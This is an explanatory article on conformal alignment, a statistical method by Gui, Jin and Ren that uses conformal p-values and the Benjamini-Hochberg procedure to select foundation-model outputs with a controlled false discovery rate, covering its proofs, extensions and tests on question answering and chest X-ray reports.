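# Zhimei Ren's conformal alignment: statistical guarantees on trusting foundation model outputs

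## Zhimei Ren and the problem of selecting cases by prediction

Conformal alignment is a statistical method for deciding which outputs of a foundation model to trust. A foundation model is a large pre-trained model, such as a language model, that people use for many tasks. Gui, Jin and Ren introduced the method in *Conformal Alignment* (2024) and tried it on question answering and on reports about X-ray images. The user chooses a criterion that a good output must meet, such as agreement with a radiologist's report, and an error rate to tolerate, say 10%. The method then selects outputs of which, on average, at most 10% fail the criterion, and leaves the rest for people to check. Gui, Jin and Ren use "alignment" only to mean that an output has a desired property, which may vary with the context.

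Zhimei Ren is an assistant professor of statistics and data science at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. Her curriculum vitae lists a bachelor's degree from Peking University in 2016, a doctorate from Stanford in 2021 under Emmanuel Candès, and two years as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Chicago under Rina Foygel Barber. She joined Wharton in July 2023, and her page there, which includes a news item from March 2026, still lists the same rank. Much of her work is in selective inference, the study of conclusions that stay valid after the data have helped decide what to look at. Her homepage lists her as a co-organiser of the field's international online seminar.

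Her two co-authors have close ties to the same advisers. Yu Gui earned a doctorate at Chicago in 2025 under Barber and Cong Ma and is now a postdoctoral researcher at Wharton with Ren and Dylan Small, according to Wharton's *Yu Gui* page. Ying Jin earned a doctorate at Stanford in 2024 under Candès and Dominik Rothenhäusler, held a fellowship at Harvard, and is now also an assistant professor in Wharton's statistics department. The paper lists the three names alphabetically, so their order doesn't show who did what.

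Conformal alignment builds on conformal selection, a procedure that Jin and Candès (2022) devised in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* for problems such as hiring and drug discovery. Ren is not an author of that paper, though Jin and Candès thank her, among others, for discussions. The paper already contains most of the reasoning that supports conformal alignment.

### Calibration and coverage

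A prediction alone doesn't show how far off it may be. One remedy is calibration, which means holding back some cases with known answers from training and using the model's errors on them to judge its likely errors on new cases. Conformal prediction uses this idea to provide a guarantee. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) begins with the simplest version, split conformal prediction. The user fits a model on one part of the data and computes its absolute error on each of the n cases in the other part, the calibration set. For coverage of 1 − α, the user sorts these errors from smallest to largest, takes the one at rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and puts a margin of that size on both sides of every new prediction.

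Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts how many days a patient will stay. Its errors on nine calibration patients, sorted by size, are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 2.0 and 3.5 days. For 80% coverage, the rank is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the interval uses the eighth error, 2.0 days. If the model predicts six days for a new patient, the interval runs from four days to eight.

The 80% comes from a counting argument. Once the new patient's stay is over, their error is a tenth number alongside the other nine. If the ten patients are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when their order changes, the new error is equally likely to hold any rank from first to tenth. It is at most 2.0 exactly when its rank is eight or lower, which has a chance of eight in ten. The argument does not depend on the quality of the model or the shape of the data, which is why statisticians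 call the method distribution-free. A poor model makes larger errors and gets wider intervals. The size of the calibration set does limit the coverage a user can ask for. With nine errors, 95% coverage would require the tenth smallest, which does not exist, so the only valid interval is infinitely wide.

Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, as are random draws without replacement from a finite pool, such as when a laboratory tests a random sample of its compound library. Exchangeability can fail when the reference cases differ systematically from the new ones. Jin and Candès give the example of a company with records of last year's applicants, who were generally more competent than average.

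Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is only of marginal coverage, which means that the interval contains the truth with the stated probability on average over all cases. If four patients in five are routine, the hospital's intervals could contain the true stay for 95% of routine patients and only 20% of complicated ones, and still have 80% coverage overall.

### Why good coverage can produce bad shortlists

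People seldom treat all predictions the same way. A drug company tests the molecules that look best, and a recruiter interviews the applicants with the highest scores. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that coverage may be far below the stated level for cases selected this way.

Jin and Candès measured how far accuracy among selected cases falls below the stated coverage, using a public dataset of 41,127 molecules screened for activity against HIV. Only about 3% of the molecules are active. In each of 100 runs they split the data at random, trained a small neural network on 60% of the molecules, calibrated on 20% and tested on the remaining 20%. Split conformal prediction gave each test molecule either the prediction set {active} or the uninformative set {active, inactive}. A natural shortlist consists of every molecule with the set {active}. Marginal coverage stayed almost exactly at its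 stated level, but about 80% of the shortlisted molecules were inactive at 90% coverage, and over 35% were still inactive at 99% coverage.

Rough arithmetic shows how both can be true. A set that contains both labels cannot miss, so every miss is a molecule with the set {active}, and those molecules are the picks. The test data hold about 8,200 molecules, so 90% coverage allows about 820 misses. Only around 250 of the molecules are active. With 820 misses, a shortlist that included every active molecule would still contain roughly three wrong molecules for each right one.

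Better predictions help, but *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (2026) notes that accurate rankings of compounds do not by themselves control the share of errors among the selected ones, because someone still has to decide where to cut the list. An old and blunt way to decide is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the tolerated error by the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates and a tolerance of 10%, each pick needs 99.99% confidence. This bounds the chance of even one wrong pick, which is far stricter than most users of a shortlist need. In Jin and Candès's simulations, the correction found almost none of the good cases.

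### Error rates for a shortlist

A company that follows up 50 molecules can usually live with a few duds. What it needs to limit is their share. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of that share, with an empty list counting as zero:

FDR = E[ wrong picks / max(1, all picks) ]

The FDR is an average over fresh draws of both the calibration data and the new cases, so a procedure with an FDR of 10% can still produce a particular list in which a quarter of the picks are wrong. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) provides upper bounds on the share of wrong picks in the actual list, which hold for a whole series of cut-offs at once.

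A procedure that selects nothing has an FDR of zero and no use. Power measures how many of the good cases the procedure finds:

Power = E[ good picks / max(1, all good cases) ]

The standard tool for keeping the FDR under a target q is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH), which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. It needs a p-value for each of the m candidates. In ordinary testing, a p-value is a number between 0 and 1 that is seldom small when the null hypothesis is true. Here the null hypothesis is that the candidate is bad. BH sorts the p-values in increasing order, finds the largest k for which the k-th is at most qk/m, and selects the candidates with the k smallest p-values.

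With five candidates and q = 0.2, the limits are 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.16 and 0.20. If the p-values are 0.01, 0.07, 0.13, 0.15 and 0.60, the procedure selects the first four candidates. The third p-value is over its limit, but the third candidate is still selected because the fourth p-value is under its own limit.

The limit slides because a cut-off of t lets through at most about mt bad candidates. If the list has k candidates on it, the bad share is at most about mt/k, and setting t = qk/m makes this bound equal to q.

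### Conformal selection

To use BH in a prediction problem, we need a suitable p-value even though nobody has observed the outcomes yet. Jin and Candès construct one from the calibration data. For each new case, they test the hypothesis that its unseen outcome Y is at most a threshold c, and they select the case if they reject the hypothesis. For the HIV data, Y is 1 for an active molecule and 0 for an inactive one, and c can be 0.5. Unlike a textbook hypothesis, which concerns a fixed property of a population, this hypothesis concerns a random outcome, and that affects how to interpret the p-values.

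The construction starts from a score V(x, y), where x stands for the features of a case and y for an outcome. The score may take any form as long as it never falls when y rises. A simple choice is the outcome minus the model's prediction. For calibration cases the score uses the true outcome. For a new case, the threshold c stands in for the missing outcome. With n calibration cases and no ties among the scores, the conformal p-value is

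p = (1 + number of calibration scores below V(x, c)) / (n + 1)

Say the model predicts 8 for a new case and the threshold is 5. The case is bad only if its outcome falls at least 3 short of the prediction. If 4 of 99 calibration outcomes fell short by more than 3, the p-value is 5/100. Jin and Candès then run BH on the p-values of all new cases, and the cases it selects form the shortlist.

The choice of score affects power but leaves the FDR guarantee intact. For yes-or-no outcomes, Jin and Candès recommend adding a large constant to the score of every good case. Good calibration cases then never enter the count, and the p-value is small when few bad calibration cases have a prediction as high as the new case's. Conformal alignment uses p-values of this kind. On the HIV data, this version of conformal selection gave the following averages over 100 random splits:

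| Target FDR | Realised FDR | Power | Molecules selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.6% | 7.9% | 26.5 |
| 20% | 19.6% | 17.4% | 64.2 |
| 50% | 49.5% | 41.0% | 240 |

The realised error is just below the target in every row, on the same data where the naive shortlist failed. But the power column shows that at a 10% target the procedure misses more than nine in ten active molecules. This may be partly because Jin and Candès trained the neural network for only three passes over the data, so that it would run on ordinary processors. Their large-sample analysis shows that power is highest when the prediction ranks cases by their probability of being good. With a weak predictor, the procedure therefore misses more good cases, but the error rate stays under control.

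### Why the guarantee holds

The proof compares the p-value with an ideal one that uses the true outcome Y in place of c, which nobody can compute because Y is unseen. The new case's score is then defined in the same way as the calibration scores, so exchangeability makes its every possible rank among the n + 1 scores equally likely, as it did for the ten hospital patients. The chance that the ideal p-value is at most t is therefore at most t.

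Suppose the hypothesis is true, so that Y is at most c. The score never falls when the outcome rises, so V(x, Y) is at most V(x, c), and at least as many calibration scores lie below V(x, c) as below V(x, Y). The computable p-value is therefore at least as large as the ideal one. A bad case can get a computable p-value of t or less only if its ideal p-value is also t or less, which happens with probability at most t.

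When there are many candidates, their p-values are dependent because they share one calibration set. If the calibration scores happen to be unusually low, every p-value rises. The best-known guarantee for BH is for independent p-values, but BH also works under this kind of positive dependence, as Angelopoulos and colleagues show for the related problem of outlier detection. Jin and Candès use that fact to bound each candidate's contribution to the FDR. When BH has selected a bad candidate, they replace its p-value with the ideal one. Lowering the p-value of a selected candidate does not change which candidates BH selects, so the calculation can use the ideal p-value. Each of the m candidates then adds at most q/m to the FDR, so the total is at most q. A second proof in the same paper requires exchangeability rather than independence, so it covers sampling without replacement. For both proofs,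 the user should fix the threshold c without looking at the calibration data, since tuning it on those data could invalidate the argument.

The p-value obeys a weaker rule than an ordinary p-value does. The proof bounds the probability that two things happen together:

P(p ≤ t and the case is bad) ≤ t

The conformal p-value bounds the joint probability that a case is bad and has p ≤ t. Ordinary p-values instead bound the probability that p ≤ t given that the case is bad, which can be much higher than the joint probability. With the score for yes-or-no outcomes, the numerator of the conformal p-value counts only bad calibration cases, while the denominator counts all calibration cases. If half of all cases are bad, a bad case gets a p-value of 0.05 or less about 10% of the time, so the joint probability is 5%, which meets the bound. If only one case in ten is bad, a bad case gets such a p-value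 about half the time. A single conformal p-value of 0.05 is therefore not strong evidence that a case is good. The joint bound is still enough for the FDR, because wrong picks are the cases that are both selected and bad.

Jin and Candès also describe a stricter variant for yes-or-no outcomes, which calibrates on bad cases alone. Its p-values are valid in the usual sense, and its FDR guarantee holds for any given mix of good and bad among the new cases. But the p-values are also larger, so the variant selects fewer cases. On the HIV data, where nearly every molecule is bad, power at the 10% FDR target falls only slightly, from 7.9% to 7.4%. On a recruitment dataset of 215 applicants, the variant found far fewer of the qualified people.

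## How conformal alignment chooses which outputs to trust

Conformal alignment treats the foundation model as fixed and is applied only to its outputs. "Aligned" describes a single output and implies nothing about the goals of the model that produced it. The abstract by Gui and colleagues refers to outputs that align with human values, but the method requires only a numerical score and a threshold. For a prompt X, the model produces an output f(X). A person or a program compares f(X) with a trusted reference, such as a radiologist's report on the same X-ray, and records an alignment score A. The output is aligned if A is above a threshold c that the user chose beforehand. New prompts come without a reference, so the scores of their outputs are unknown.

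### The algorithm

The user needs a set of reference data, a batch of m new prompts and a target FDR of α. The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the foundation model on every reference prompt and score each output against its reference.
2. Split the reference data at random into a training set and a calibration set of size n.
3. On the training set, fit the alignment predictor, a small model that estimates the alignment score without seeing the reference. A logistic regression will do, with inputs such as how closely several answers to the same prompt agree.
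4. Apply the predictor to all calibration outputs and all new outputs.
5. Compute a conformal p-value for each new output.
6. Run BH on the m p-values at level α. Use the outputs it selects and leave the rest to people.

The p-value for new output j is

p_j = (1 + number of unaligned calibration outputs predicted at least as high as j) / (n + 1)

The added 1 stands for the new output itself, which may also be bad.

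Suppose there are 99 calibration outputs and five new outputs, and the target FDR is 0.10.

| New output | Unaligned calibration outputs predicted at least as high | p-value | BH limit | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | yes |
| B | 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | yes |
| C | 4 | 0.05 | 0.06 | yes |
| D | 11 | 0.12 | 0.08 | no |
| E | 30 | 0.31 | 0.10 | no |

C has the largest p-value that is within its limit, so the algorithm selects A, B and C. A person checks D and E.

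The same rule has a second form, which Gui and colleagues use to analyse power. For any cut-off on the predicted score, the calibration set provides an estimate of the error rate among the new outputs above it:

estimated FDR = m/(n + 1) × (1 + unaligned calibration outputs above the cut-off) / (new outputs above the cut-off)

The algorithm uses the lowest cut-off at which this estimate is at most α. In the example, a cut-off just below C gives an estimate of 5/100 × 5/3, or 8.3%. Lowering the cut-off to include D gives 5/100 × 12/4, or 15%, which is over the target.

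### The guarantee and its proof

By Theorem 3.1 of the paper, the FDR of this procedure is at most α for any foundation model and any α between 0 and 1. The main condition is that, given the other new cases, each new prompt and its unseen reference must be exchangeable with the calibration data. The theorem also requires that no two predicted scores tie, which adding a little random noise ensures, and that the scores be bounded, as estimated probabilities are.

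The proof turns the problem into one that Jin and Candès had already solved. Write g(x) for the predicted score, and define

V(x, a) = 2M − g(x) if a > c, and −g(x) otherwise

This is their score for yes-or-no outcomes, where the large constant 2M keeps aligned calibration outputs out of the count. Unaligned calibration outputs and new outputs both have a V of −g(x), so p_j uses the same count as conformal selection, and the theorem for exchangeable data applies directly. Gui and colleagues say they add to conformal selection by arguing that the FDR is a useful target for foundation model outputs, turning alignment into a number that a small model can predict, and testing the whole pipeline.

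None of the conditions requires an accurate predictor. If 30% of outputs are unaligned and the predicted scores are pure noise, about 30% of the outputs above any cut-off are unaligned. The estimated FDR therefore stays near 30%, and at a 10% target the algorithm will usually select nothing. A good predictor ranks unaligned outputs lower, so few remain near the top. With large samples, the cut-off settles where unaligned outputs make up a fraction α of everything above it, unless the whole batch already meets the target. The power is then the fraction of all aligned outputs that score above that cut-off.

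The share of prompts that get a usable answer also depends on the foundation model. At 50% power, that share is 40% if 80% of the model's outputs are aligned, but only 10% if 20% are aligned.

### What a small calibration set costs

The theorem holds for a calibration set of any size, but a small set makes the p-values coarse, because none can be below 1/(n + 1). In their smallest experiments, Gui and colleagues had 100 reference outputs. They used 20 to tune the predictor's inputs, 50 to fit the predictor and 30 for calibration, then selected from 500 new outputs. The smallest possible p-value was 1/31, or about 0.032. At a target of 0.05, the BH limit for k picks is 0.05k/500, which first reaches 1/31 at k = 323. The algorithm must therefore select at least 323 of the 500 outputs or none at all. Every pick must score higher than every unaligned calibration output, since the next possible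 p-value, 2/31, is above the largest BH limit, 0.05.

In general, the algorithm selects either nothing or at least a fraction 1/(α(n + 1)) of the batch. In this example, the smallest nonempty selection falls from 323 outputs to 67 with 150 calibration outputs, and to 17 with 600. With fewer than 19 calibration outputs, the algorithm can never select anything at a 5% target.

Outputs used for calibration can't also be used to fit the predictor. Gui and colleagues recommend using 20% of the reference data for tuning and 30% to 50% for fitting the predictor, which leaves 30% to 50% for calibration. With 2,000 reference questions, they found slightly lower power when they used 10% or 70% of the data for fitting.

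The calibration labels must also be correct. Suppose a checker wrongly passes a quarter of the bad calibration outputs, regardless of their predicted scores, and makes no other mistakes. The count in the p-value is then about a quarter too low, and the FDR can reach about 13% when the target is 10%. *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses* (2026) adapts conformal selection to contaminated calibration data and lists language model alignment among its applications.

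### An average can hide a bad batch

The FDR is an average, so controlling it does not limit the share of errors in any single batch. In the worked example, one mistake among the three picks would make that share 33%. If an organisation reuses one calibration set for a hundred batches, and that set happens to contain unusually few bad outputs with high predictions, the error rate may be too high in all hundred.

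*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* gives bounds on the error share in a single batch. The method starts from the ideal p-values in the proof for conformal selection. Under exchangeability, their joint distribution depends only on the sizes of the calibration set and the batch, so a computer can simulate it with random numbers. The simulations show how many ideal p-values could plausibly fall below each cut-off, which limits how many picks can be bad. Dividing that limit by the number of picks gives a bound on the error share that holds at all cut-offs at once, at a confidence level the user chooses, such as 90%. In 92 of 100 trial runs on data about drugs and their protein targets, the 90% bound stayed above the true error share at every cut-off.

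These bounds also let the user choose the cut-off after looking at the results, which the FDR guarantee does not allow. In one test, a simulated analyst began with a 5% target and raised it in steps of five percentage points until BH selected at least 5% of the candidates. The final target was below the true share of mistakes, while the new bound stayed above that share. Like Theorem 3.1, the bounds assume exchangeability, and they can be loose at any single cut-off, including the BH cut-off.

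### FDR and the risk of selective prediction

Research on selective prediction, in which a model may abstain from answering, often uses a different error measure. It calls this measure the risk, and statisticians call it the marginal FDR:

marginal FDR = E[ wrong picks ] / E[ all picks ]

The FDR averages the share of bad picks over batches, so a batch with ten picks counts as much as a batch with a hundred. The marginal FDR gives every pick the same weight. Suppose nine batches in ten have ten picks, all good, and the tenth has 100 picks, half of them bad. The FDR is 5%. The marginal FDR is 5/19, or 26%, which is also the share of bad outputs among all those the user relies on over many batches.

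Gui and colleagues prefer the FDR to the marginal FDR because, if every output in a batch is bad, selecting any of them makes the marginal FDR 100%. No method that ever selects something can control it in that case. They also say that an existing method for bounding the risk may be too cautious, because it searches a grid of cut-offs and corrects for all of them. The choice matters less in large samples, where both measures approach the same value under mild conditions.

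The difference is greatest when the batch is a single output. BH then selects the output if its p-value is at most α, and the FDR is the probability that the output is both selected and bad. If the algorithm selects 4% of outputs and all of those are bad, it still meets a 5% FDR target, even though the marginal FDR is 100%. This could happen if the predictor ranks the worst outputs highest. Large batches protect against this because BH's p-value cutoff depends on the fraction of outputs selected. To select 20 outputs out of 500, BH requires p-values of 0.002 or less. If the top 4% of predictions were all bad, the calibration set would also contain many bad outputs with high predictions, and most of the p-values would be well above 0.002. Users who can wait for a batch therefore get a more useful guarantee than users who test each output alone.

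### When new prompts differ from the reference data

Exchangeability fails if users start to ask different kinds of questions or if a hospital begins to treat different patients. It also fails if the developer updates the foundation model and the calibration outputs come from the old version. The user can correct for an update simply by running the reference prompts through the new model, scoring the outputs and calibrating again. Other changes are harder to handle. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested a related method, which removes doubtful claims from a language model's answers, on three datasets. The filter was not robust when the calibration claims came from a different distribution than the test claims. Some ways of scoring the claims seemed to be more robust, but they greatly reduced power.

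A change in the proportion of bad outputs is enough to break the guarantee. Suppose 20% of calibration outputs are bad but 40% of new ones are, and the bad outputs look the same in both sets. Each bad output is still as likely to get a small p-value, but bad outputs are twice as common, so a 10% target permits an FDR of up to about 20%. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* analyses this kind of change and points out that, for a fixed score, its rank arguments only require bad cases to have the same score distribution in both datasets. The stricter variant of conformal selection, which calibrates on bad cases alone, suits this situation.

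If the mix of prompts changes, reweighting can help. Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, give each case a weight w(x), the ratio of how common its features are among new cases to how common they are in the calibration data. For conformal alignment, the p-value becomes

p_j = (w_j + total weight of unaligned calibration outputs predicted at least as high as j) / (w_j + total weight of all calibration outputs)

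Suppose 10% of a hospital's calibration images come from intensive care, but 50% of its new images do. Intensive-care images get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and the others get 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. A bad report on an intensive-care image then counts nine times as much as a bad report on an image from elsewhere in the hospital.

The weights complicate the proof because a p-value can be small simply when the calibration cases have small weights. The p-values may lose the positive dependence that ensures BH controls the FDR, and Jin and Candès's proof for BH applies only in the limit of a large calibration set. They developed another procedure for finite samples. For each candidate, it recomputes the other candidates' p-values, runs BH as if the candidate's own p-value were zero, and uses the number of selections to set the limit for that candidate's p-value. A final step prunes the list. BH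 with weighted p-values also controlled the FDR in all their experiments.

This remedy assumes that only the distribution of observed features has shifted, so outputs for prompts with the same features are as likely to be aligned as before. The exact guarantee also assumes that the user knows the weights. If the estimated weights are wrong by a factor of at most γ, the FDR bound grows from q to roughly qγ² for a large batch. With γ = 1.5, a 10% target becomes a bound of about 22%.

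Observed features may not capture the whole change. For instance, radiologists might adopt a stricter reporting standard, so that the same report on the same image no longer counts as aligned. In *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, Ai and Ren (2024) treat changes in the features separately from changes in the outcome given the features. For the first, they estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. For the second, they guard against the worst change up to a limit ρ. If change is measured by total variation and ρ is 0.05, no event's probability can change by more than five percentage points. An interval built for 95% coverage then keeps at least 90% coverage, provided the weights are right.

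The user has to supply ρ, because new cases without outcomes contain no information about this kind of change. Ai and Ren guarantee the coverage of prediction intervals. Their result does not bound the FDR of a list of selected outputs, so it does not carry over directly to conformal alignment.

### Outputs that arrive one at a time

A chatbot has to select or reject each answer as it arrives. Rerunning BH after every arrival may withdraw an earlier selection. With a target of 0.10, for example, BH selects a first output with a p-value of 0.10. If the second output has a p-value of 0.20, the limits become 0.05 and 0.10, and neither output qualifies, but a doctor may already have acted on the first.

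*Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) makes selections permanent. The user fixes a sequence of positive numbers γ₁, γ₂ and so on, whose sum is at most one. After each arrival, the procedure finds the largest k for which at least k outputs have p-values within their limits, where the limit for the jth output is kqγ_j. It then selects those outputs. New arrivals never lower k, so the limits never fall and selected outputs stay selected. An output that missed its limit may still qualify later.

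Liu and colleagues prove that the FDR is at most q at every time step. They tested the method on several tasks, including some with language model outputs. On a recruitment dataset, its power after 200 arrivals was about 0.8, compared with about 0.1 for a Bonferroni correction. The proof assumes exchangeable data, so it doesn't cover distribution shift, which is more likely in a long stream than in a single batch. Because the γ's add up to a fixed total, the limits for late arrivals are also very small unless the procedure has already made many picks.

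The procedure can use later feedback about which outputs were good. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) starts from a method that uses part of an error budget on every test and regains some with each selection. When feedback shows that an output was good, selecting it could not have been a mistake, so the new method restores the part of the budget used on that test. It also adds cases with known outcomes to the calibration set.

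Someone has to provide the feedback, though it may come late or only for selected outputs. For X-ray reports, a radiologist would have to read at least some of the images that the system had already approved. For conformal p-values, Lu and colleagues guarantee control of the marginal FDR, so a user who switches from batches to this method also changes the error measure.

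## Tests on question answering and X-ray reports, and comparison with other methods

Gui and colleagues tested conformal alignment on random splits of existing datasets, so their calibration and test cases were exchangeable by construction. The theorem therefore implied that the FDR would stay under the target. The experiments were more useful for measuring power with real models and a simple predictor.

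### Question answering

For question answering, Gui and colleagues used two 13-billion-parameter language models from Meta, OPT-13B (2022) and LLaMA-2-13B-chat (2023), both far weaker than current models. The models answered 8,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA without supporting text, and 7,700 questions from CoQA with a passage to read in the prompt. An answer counted as right if its rouge-L score against the reference answer was at least 0.3. Rouge-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, relative to their lengths. Each run used 100, 500 or 2,000 reference questions and selected answers from a batch of 500 new questions. The results are averages over 500 runs.

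The realised FDR stayed close to the target for both models, but power differed sharply. At a 5% target on TriviaQA, the method found about half of LLaMA-2's good answers and almost none of OPT's. OPT got about half of the questions wrong, and LLaMA-2 about a quarter.

LLaMA-2 answers about 375 of 500 questions correctly. At 50% power and a 5% error rate, the method would select about 190 correct answers and 10 wrong ones. A person would have to review the other 300, although about 60% of those are correct.

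Some of that work is unavoidable. Kotte (2026) points out in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* that if a model gets a fraction μ of questions wrong, any method that keeps the error rate among accepted answers at α must withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the model's answers. For LLaMA-2 at a 5% target, this minimum is 21%, or about 105 of the 500 answers. The method withheld nearly 200 more because the predictor could not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough.

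### Which signals predict a good answer

Gui and colleagues based most of the predictor's inputs on how consistent the model's answers were. They sampled 20 answers to each question, treated the first as the output, and compared all 20 with one another. The simplest comparison was Jaccard similarity, the number of words that appear in both answers divided by the number that appear in either. "The solar system" and "solar system" have a similarity of 2/3. Gui and colleagues also used a smaller language model to judge whether one answer implied or contradicted another. They used these judgements to compute, for example, the number of distinct meanings among the 20 answers.

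Another input was self-evaluation, the probability that the language model assigned to "true" when prompted with its own answer and asked whether that answer was true.

When Gui and colleagues trained the predictor on one input at a time, measures based on word overlap gave the highest power, while self-evaluation and the number of distinct meanings gave the lowest. Logistic regression worked about as well as more complex predictors, and a few hundred reference questions were enough for fairly high power. Larger reference sets helped slightly, mostly at strict targets, and made the results more stable. Fitting the predictor therefore requires little data or compute, but sampling 20 answers to every question is computationally demanding.

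### The case against heuristic scores

A simpler approach is to trust the model's own confidence. For a 10% error target, a user could accept every answer that the model rates at least 90% likely to be true. This would work if the ratings were accurate probabilities. Gui and colleagues tried it on both datasets, and it missed the error target and found fewer good answers than conformal alignment. On CoQA it missed every target they tried. LLaMA-2 appeared more overconfident than OPT, so a better model does not necessarily give more reliable ratings.

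The self-evaluation ratings were too high and ranked answers poorly, and calibration fixes only the first problem. With self-evaluation as the predictor's only input, conformal alignment kept the FDR under the target, but its power was still low. A predictor that combines self-evaluation with other inputs can use whatever information the ratings contain without assuming they are accurate.

The problem extends beyond self-evaluation. The 2026 review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* describes most current uncertainty scores for language models as heuristic. Researchers check that the scores correlate with errors but do not derive them as estimates of a defined quantity.

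Still, raw self-ratings are an easy baseline to beat. A careful engineer would tune the cut-off on labelled data, and Uddin and Bauer (2026) tested a baseline of this kind in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*. Their system sends a question to Mixtral-8x7B if that model is likely to suffice, and otherwise to GPT-4, which costs 24.5 times as much. The tuned baseline exceeded the error limit on a set of maths problems, while the calibrated version stayed within its guarantee. Across a wider range of tasks, Kotte found that heuristic rules missed the target in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings. Some heuristics therefore work most of the time, but calibration is useful because a user can't tell in advance which settings will fail.

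### Chest X-ray reports

For the second test, Gui and colleagues built their own report generator by joining a vision transformer, which encodes the image, to the small language model GPT-2. They fine-tuned the pair on 43,300 examples from MIMIC-CXR, a dataset of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. The generator wrote ten reports for each new image. The first was the output, and the predictor used the similarity among all ten. Self-evaluation was not available for this model.

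Gui and colleagues scored each generated report with CheXbert, a program that labels radiology reports for 14 observations, such as pneumonia. They recorded each observation as positive or not positive, and counted a report as aligned if at least 12 of its 14 labels matched those for the radiologist's report.

The FDR was again close to the target. Power was lower than in question answering, which Gui and colleagues attribute to the harder task and limited fine-tuning data. About 500 reference cases were enough for useful power. Word overlap was again the best predictor.

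In one run, the cut-off for the predicted score was 0.592. One generated report described a substantially enlarged heart and little change since the previous scan, but the radiologist had found a heart of normal size and a substantial increase in cloudy areas across both lungs. The report's predicted score was 0.194, so the method left it for a person. The method selected another report, with a score of 0.875, that described clear lungs and a normal heart outline, as the radiologist's did. This report omitted the mild degenerative changes that the radiologist had seen in the spine but still counted as aligned.

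### Errors in the labels

The guarantee concerns the labels, and automatic labels can be wrong. For a TriviaQA question about the club where Sally Bowles works in the 1972 film *Cabaret*, LLaMA-2 correctly answered "Kit Kat Klub". The reference answer was "KitKat", written as one word, so the two answers had no words in common and LLaMA-2's was labelled wrong. Its predicted score of 0.505 was above that run's cut-off of 0.388, so the method selected it, and the selection was counted as an error.

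The scoring can also accept wrong answers. If the reference were "Franklin Roosevelt", the answer "Theodore Roosevelt" would have a rouge-L score of 0.5 and pass. An X-ray report could miss both a pneumonia and a collapsed lung and still count as aligned if the other 12 labels matched. The scoring also treats "uncertain" as not positive, so a report that raises a possible pneumonia gets the same label as one that rules it out.

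Gui and colleagues used the same rules to label the calibration cases and to measure the FDR, so their results can't reveal such errors. They acknowledge that CheXbert can disagree with human evaluation and suggest repeating the test with human labels.

The effect of a labelling error depends on its direction. *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses* reports simulations with noise added to the calibration outcomes. The FDR rose well above the target when the noise made outcomes look better than they were, but stayed under control, with a sharp loss of power, when the noise made them look worse. Even noise that averaged zero cut power by more than 20%. Mistakes like the one about the Kit Kat Klub therefore mainly cause the method to miss good answers, while lenient scoring of X-ray reports could let through more bad reports than the target allows.

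The same paper proposes a correction that estimates the number of false selections from noisy labels and controls the FDR in the limit of large samples. To use such a correction here, someone would probably have to check a sample of labels by hand to learn how often the automatic rule makes each kind of error.

Sometimes nobody can obtain correct labels. Lu, Chi and Zhang (2026), in *Denoised Conformal Alignment for Reliable Selection of Conditional Average Treatment Effect*, apply conformal alignment to predictions of how much a treatment would help a particular kind of patient. The true error of such a prediction cannot be observed, because no patient can both receive the treatment and go without it, so they calibrate on estimated errors instead. They show that FDR control depends much more on whether each estimate falls on the same side of the threshold as the true error than on the exact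 size of the error. For question answering, this suggests that a crude measure such as rouge-L is good enough if it usually classifies answers correctly.

### Answer sets and shortened answers

Two earlier methods change what the user receives, and they give different kinds of guarantee.

In *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023), Quach, Fisch and colleagues describe a method that returns a set of candidate answers that probably contains at least one good one. It samples answers one by one, discards those that look poor or repeat earlier ones, and stops when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough. If each sample independently had a 50% chance of being good, four samples would contain a good one 94% of the time. Real samples are not independent and their quality is unknown, so Quach and colleagues use calibration data to set the thresholds for quality, similarity and stopping. In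 tests on trivia questions, news summaries and X-ray reports, the average rate of sets without a good answer never exceeded the target. Their X-ray test required all 14 CheXbert labels to match, which made it stricter than the later test by Gui and colleagues.

The user still has to find the good answer in the set. Gui and colleagues ran this method on TriviaQA with LLaMA-2 and found that over 40% of the sets held four or more distinct items. For nearly 30% of the questions, acceptable answers made up less than a fifth of the set. For a question about the name of the brothel in *The Best Little Whorehouse in Texas*, the method returned "chicken ranch", which is correct, along with "miss monas", "miss mona's" and "miss monas bordello". Because some of the distinct items are only different spellings, the count may overstate how many real alternatives a user faces. Answer sets are most useful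 when checking a candidate is much easier than producing one, such as when a program can run tests on several versions of a piece of code.

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, remove doubtful claims instead. They have GPT-4 split an answer into separate claims, then score each claim by how many of five other sampled answers also contain it. For each calibration answer, they find the lowest cut-off that leaves only true claims. They then rank these cut-offs to choose one for new answers, as in split conformal prediction. This guarantees that, with a stated probability, everything left in a new answer is correct.

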